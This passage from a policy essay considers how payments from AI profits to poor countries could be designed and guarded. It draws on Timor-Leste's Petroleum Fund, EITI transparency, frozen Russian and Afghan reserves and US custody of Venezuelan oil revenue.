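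Conditions on AI money would be easier to enforce than the World Bank's conditions on Chad's oil revenue. Chad could sell its oil even if the Bank objected to its budget, whereas a government living on AI transfers would depend on the payer for the money itself. The payer would have this leverage for as long as the payments continued.

### Timor-Leste's exception

Timor-Leste, a country of 1.4 million people, began with better prospects. When it regained independence in 2002 it had no foreign debt and little corruption, and it chose its own rules. Under a 2005 law, all oil and gas revenue goes into a Petroleum Fund, which the central bank invests abroad. Money can leave the fund only for the state budget, with parliament's approval. The law also sets a guideline for each year's withdrawal:

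sustainable income = 3% × (money in the fund + value of expected oil and gas revenue)

The fund holds about $18 billion and the existing fields have stopped producing, so the guideline for 2027 is $540 million. Parliament may approve more if the government argues that this serves the country's long-term interests.

The government has made that argument almost every year. *The Resource Curse in Timor-Leste* (Scheiner, 2026) reports that the government had withdrawn $18.9 billion by the end of 2025, when the guideline allowed $10.4 billion. The withdrawals paid for 83 percent of all state spending. Scheiner, who works for La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group often critical of the government, notes that the government never explained why every year was exceptional.

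The 2027 budget continues the pattern. La'o Hamutuk's *2027 General State Budget* (2026) records that ministers set a $2.1 billion ceiling in July, then proposed $2.57 billion in September. RTP's *Timor-Leste continua a gastar "muito mais" do que as suas receitas* (2026) reports a planned withdrawal of $1.35 billion, apparently on top of the $540 million guideline amount. The total, $1.89 billion, would be 3.5 times the guideline. At that rate, the fund would last 12 to 13 years if it earned 4 percent a year, close to the government's projection that the money could run out by 2039. Domestic revenue covers only 12 percent of the budget, and the IMF (2026) is still urging the government to prepare faster for a value-added tax.

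Exceeding the guideline could have been sensible. Indonesian forces had destroyed the electricity system in 1999, and a poor country may gain more from a power line than from shares in a foreign company. But much of the money went to projects with little return, including an airport and a stretch of highway that few people use. Health and education together get 15 percent of the 2026 budget. Between 2014 and 2024, private employers added only 4,400 jobs, while the working-age population grew by 220,000.

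The government also used the fund's money without going through the budget. In 2019 the state oil company borrowed $650 million from the fund to buy most of an undeveloped gas field. The loan counted as one of the fund's investments, so it never appeared as spending. The company's auditors later told it to value its stake at zero.

Timor-Leste is a serious counterexample to the strongest claims about rentier states. It depends on outside income as much as many oil monarchies do, yet it has had six constitutional changes of government, and its people enjoy civil and political rights. Each corruption case identified so far involved less than $20 million, and courts have tried and sentenced many of the perpetrators. In 2009 the central bank and advisers to the country's petroleum fund stopped a plan to put $1.2 billion into a fictitious company. Not all of this record can be credited to the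 fund, because a population that had fought for independence might have insisted on democracy whatever the rules about oil.

The rules limited theft better than they limited spending, partly because voters wanted the spending. Scheiner concludes that a democracy may be unable to write a law that later politicians cannot weaken. Making such a rule permanent would take someone outside the country with the power to enforce it. The World Bank tried to play that role in Chad.

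### What publishing the accounts achieves

A milder safeguard is to make the income public and leave enforcement to citizens. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in 2003, companies disclose what they pay a government for oil, gas and minerals, and the government discloses what it receives. In each country, a committee of officials, companies and civic groups oversees the process.

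Voconiq and Square Circle's *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022) drew on case studies of ten countries, interviews and surveys. It found that the initiative had made available data that many countries would not otherwise have published. But few reports had directly exposed corruption, and wider improvements in governance were inconsistent. In some places, local officials and civic groups had never heard of the initiative. Members of the public surveyed in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria cared more about safety and local jobs than about financial transparency.

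Much of this evidence is the opinion of the initiative's participants. Countries also choose whether to join, so nobody knows how the same governments would have behaved had they not joined. *Has the EITI been successful?*, a review by the Norwegian institute CMI, separates the initiative's operational goals, such as publishing reports, from developmental ones, such as reducing corruption. A country can meet all the operational goals without making progress on the developmental ones. In 2010 Timor-Leste became the third country to be certified as compliant, but according to Scheiner few people there use or understand what the government publishes.

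AI payments would be easier to publish than oil revenue, because a single payer could announce one amount per country on one day.

### Five designs for AI money

Each of the designs below reduces one of the feared effects and tends to worsen another.

| Design | What it mainly reduces | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula instead of yearly votes | The payer's power to threaten a cut | Support for dictators, who would keep receiving the money |
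| Owned claims instead of gifts | The company's leverage | The tax bargain, if the state is the owner |
| Several payers | Any one payer's leverage | Enforcement of conditions against theft |
| An endowment paid in advance | The risk of a sudden stop | Theft or overspending of the capital |
| Grants that match domestic taxes | The decay of taxation | The payer's leverage, and hardship when tax receipts fall |

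A formula could give each country a set share of AI profits, averaged over five years. If profits halved, the payment would fall by only 10 percent in the first year. Denmark's grant to Greenland shows that a law can keep the paying country's ministers from using the money as leverage in a dispute, but its legislature could still change the formula.

In the earlier example of a government that collects 20 in taxes and receives 40 from abroad, a single foreign payer could cut the budget by 67 percent. If four payers gave 10 each, any one could cut it by only 17 percent. Splitting the payments would protect the government much less if all four payers were American companies subject to the same orders from Washington. Having several payers could also let a ruler turn to whichever one scrutinized the government least.

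An endowment that provides $60 a year per inhabitant under Timor-Leste's 3 percent rule would require the payer to hand over $2,000 per inhabitant at the start, or more than $40 billion for Malawi. The recipient would no longer have to worry that the payer might stop paying. But a corrupt president could steal or borrow against $2,000 per inhabitant instead of $60, and the payer would have little left to withhold in response.

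Matching grants are the only one of the five rules that directly rewards taxation. Suppose the payer adds $1 for every $1 of tax. Malawi collects $66 per inhabitant, so it would receive another $66. A government that cut taxes by $10 would lose $20 of revenue, compared with $10 under a fixed grant. But if AI destroyed half of the tax base, the payment would also halve, when people needed it most. Kenya, which collects $330, would get five times as much per person as Malawi unless the payer matched richer countries at a lower rate. The payer would also have to inspect the accounts, since a government could tax a state company and secretly return the money. And the grant would be the same whether people paid their taxes willingly or under threat of violence.

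Paying people first and then taxing back some of the money avoids several of these problems. The planners in Chad briefly considered giving part of the oil revenue directly to citizens, but rejected the idea as impractical and too great an intrusion on the country's sovereignty. Anyone paying AI profits directly to citizens might meet the same objection from the government they were trying to bypass.

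### Who controls the capital

The case for owned claims depends on who owns them. In a June 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell and Anson Ho compare ways of sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI and robots that can do people's jobs. They rank the schemes by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces the income.

Plain income payments give citizens the least control, because they can only vote for politicians, who then tax and regulate the companies. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever the company moves. With individual holdings, citizens vote their own shares and receive the dividends without going through the state. Citizens would have the most control if each owned equipment with a shutdown switch, which would replace the power to strike once nobody works. Trammell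 and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly, but they include it to make the principle clear.

The ranking isn't strict. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who never coordinate. Individual holders might sell too early, so a scheme could restrict sales.

Trammell and Ho have in mind citizens of the companies' own country. Citizens of other countries lack even the weakest kind of control. Malawians, for example, cannot vote in American elections. A Malawian public fund could vote its shares, but it would seldom own enough to affect the result. A Malawian who owned a server in Virginia could switch it off only as long as the American authorities allowed it.

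American tax law favors public funds over citizens who own shares directly. By default, the United States takes 30 percent of dividends paid to foreigners, but it exempts much of this income if the owner is a foreign government. On an exempt dividend of $100, the government would receive the full amount, while citizens who held the same shares would get $70. Poor countries would therefore have a reason to choose public ownership, which does more harm to the tax bargain.

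The host government can also change the tax to get something it wants. In 2025 a provision in a US congressional bill would have raised taxes on investors from countries that imposed what the bill defined as unfair taxes on American companies, including some digital services taxes. Congress dropped the provision after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum tax.

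### When the host government freezes the assets

Kuwait's foreign investments survived the Iraqi invasion because the governments holding them sided with Kuwait. Russia's central bank lost access to about €210 billion in the European Union (EU) after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house. At first, EU governments had to vote every six months to renew the freeze. Dawn's *EU agrees to freeze Russian assets* reports that in December 2025 they agreed to keep the money frozen for as long as needed.

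The EU has not confiscated Russia's frozen capital. According to the Italian research institute IAI, since 2024 the EU has supported Ukraine with the extraordinary profits Euroclear makes by reinvesting the frozen money. The EU treats these profits as belonging to Euroclear, not Russia. A country that lived on its dividends would benefit little from keeping legal title to its capital while someone else used the income.

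Legal rights did give Russia some protection. At a summit that December, EU leaders decided against using the assets to back a loan to Ukraine and borrowed €90 billion instead. According to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets for Ukraine*, one reason was the risk of claims under an investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg had signed with the Soviet Union. Russia could also retaliate. Fortune (2025) reports that Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear in Moscow and that Euroclear had about €17 billion in Russia. A legal scholar quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* thinks the question has only been postponed. Malawi could sign an investment treaty, but it would not have billions of dollars in American assets to seize in retaliation.

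A country can lose access to its foreign assets without doing anything comparable to invading Ukraine. When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that the country's central bank held in New York. It later moved half to a fund in Switzerland meant to benefit the Afghan people, and kept the rest frozen while families of victims of the September 11 attacks pursued claims to the money. The freeze kept the money from the Taliban, but it also deprived the country of most of its reserves during an economic collapse.

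### Guardians and their leverage

An outside guardian can stop a government from stealing money only if the guardian can refuse to release it, and that power also lets the guardian demand favors. A January 2026 US order on Venezuelan oil revenue openly combines protection with leverage. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Safeguards Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026) describes the money as Venezuela's sovereign property in US custody. The order protects the money from Venezuela's creditors, forbids any transfer that the US government has not authorized, and states that its purpose is to advance American foreign policy. The law firm Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Shields Venezuelan Oil Revenue in US Government Custody* (2026) interprets the order as centralizing control of the funds in the US government.

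The first $500 million went to an account in Qatar under US supervision. By early February about two-thirds of it had reached banks in Venezuela, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Venezuelans may be better off with US supervision than with officials who could take everything, but it leaves the United States to decide when they get the rest.

A rule that let a guardian delay payments but not cancel them could limit what it extracts from a government. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 50 percent chance of losing its 40 a year, and had no other payer, would accept any demand that cost it less than 20. If a year's delay costs the government 5 percent of the money, it stands to lose only 2, and at the same odds the guardian can extract no more than 1. The guardian could still withhold the money while a thief was in office. But a government that has to pay its soldiers this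 month may fear a delay almost as much as a cancellation, as Chad's probably did in 2006, when rebels were near the capital.

The guardian could also be a board from several countries, including recipients, with no right to keep the money it withheld. The proposed World Sovereign Fund and the Windfall Trust's global dividend would need a board like this to decide when to stop a payment. Requiring many governments to agree makes abuse harder, but they can drop the requirement when it gets in their way. Until December 2025, the EU had to vote every six months to renew its freeze on Russia's money, and Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the freeze by refusing. The other EU governments removed that risk by abolishing the vote.
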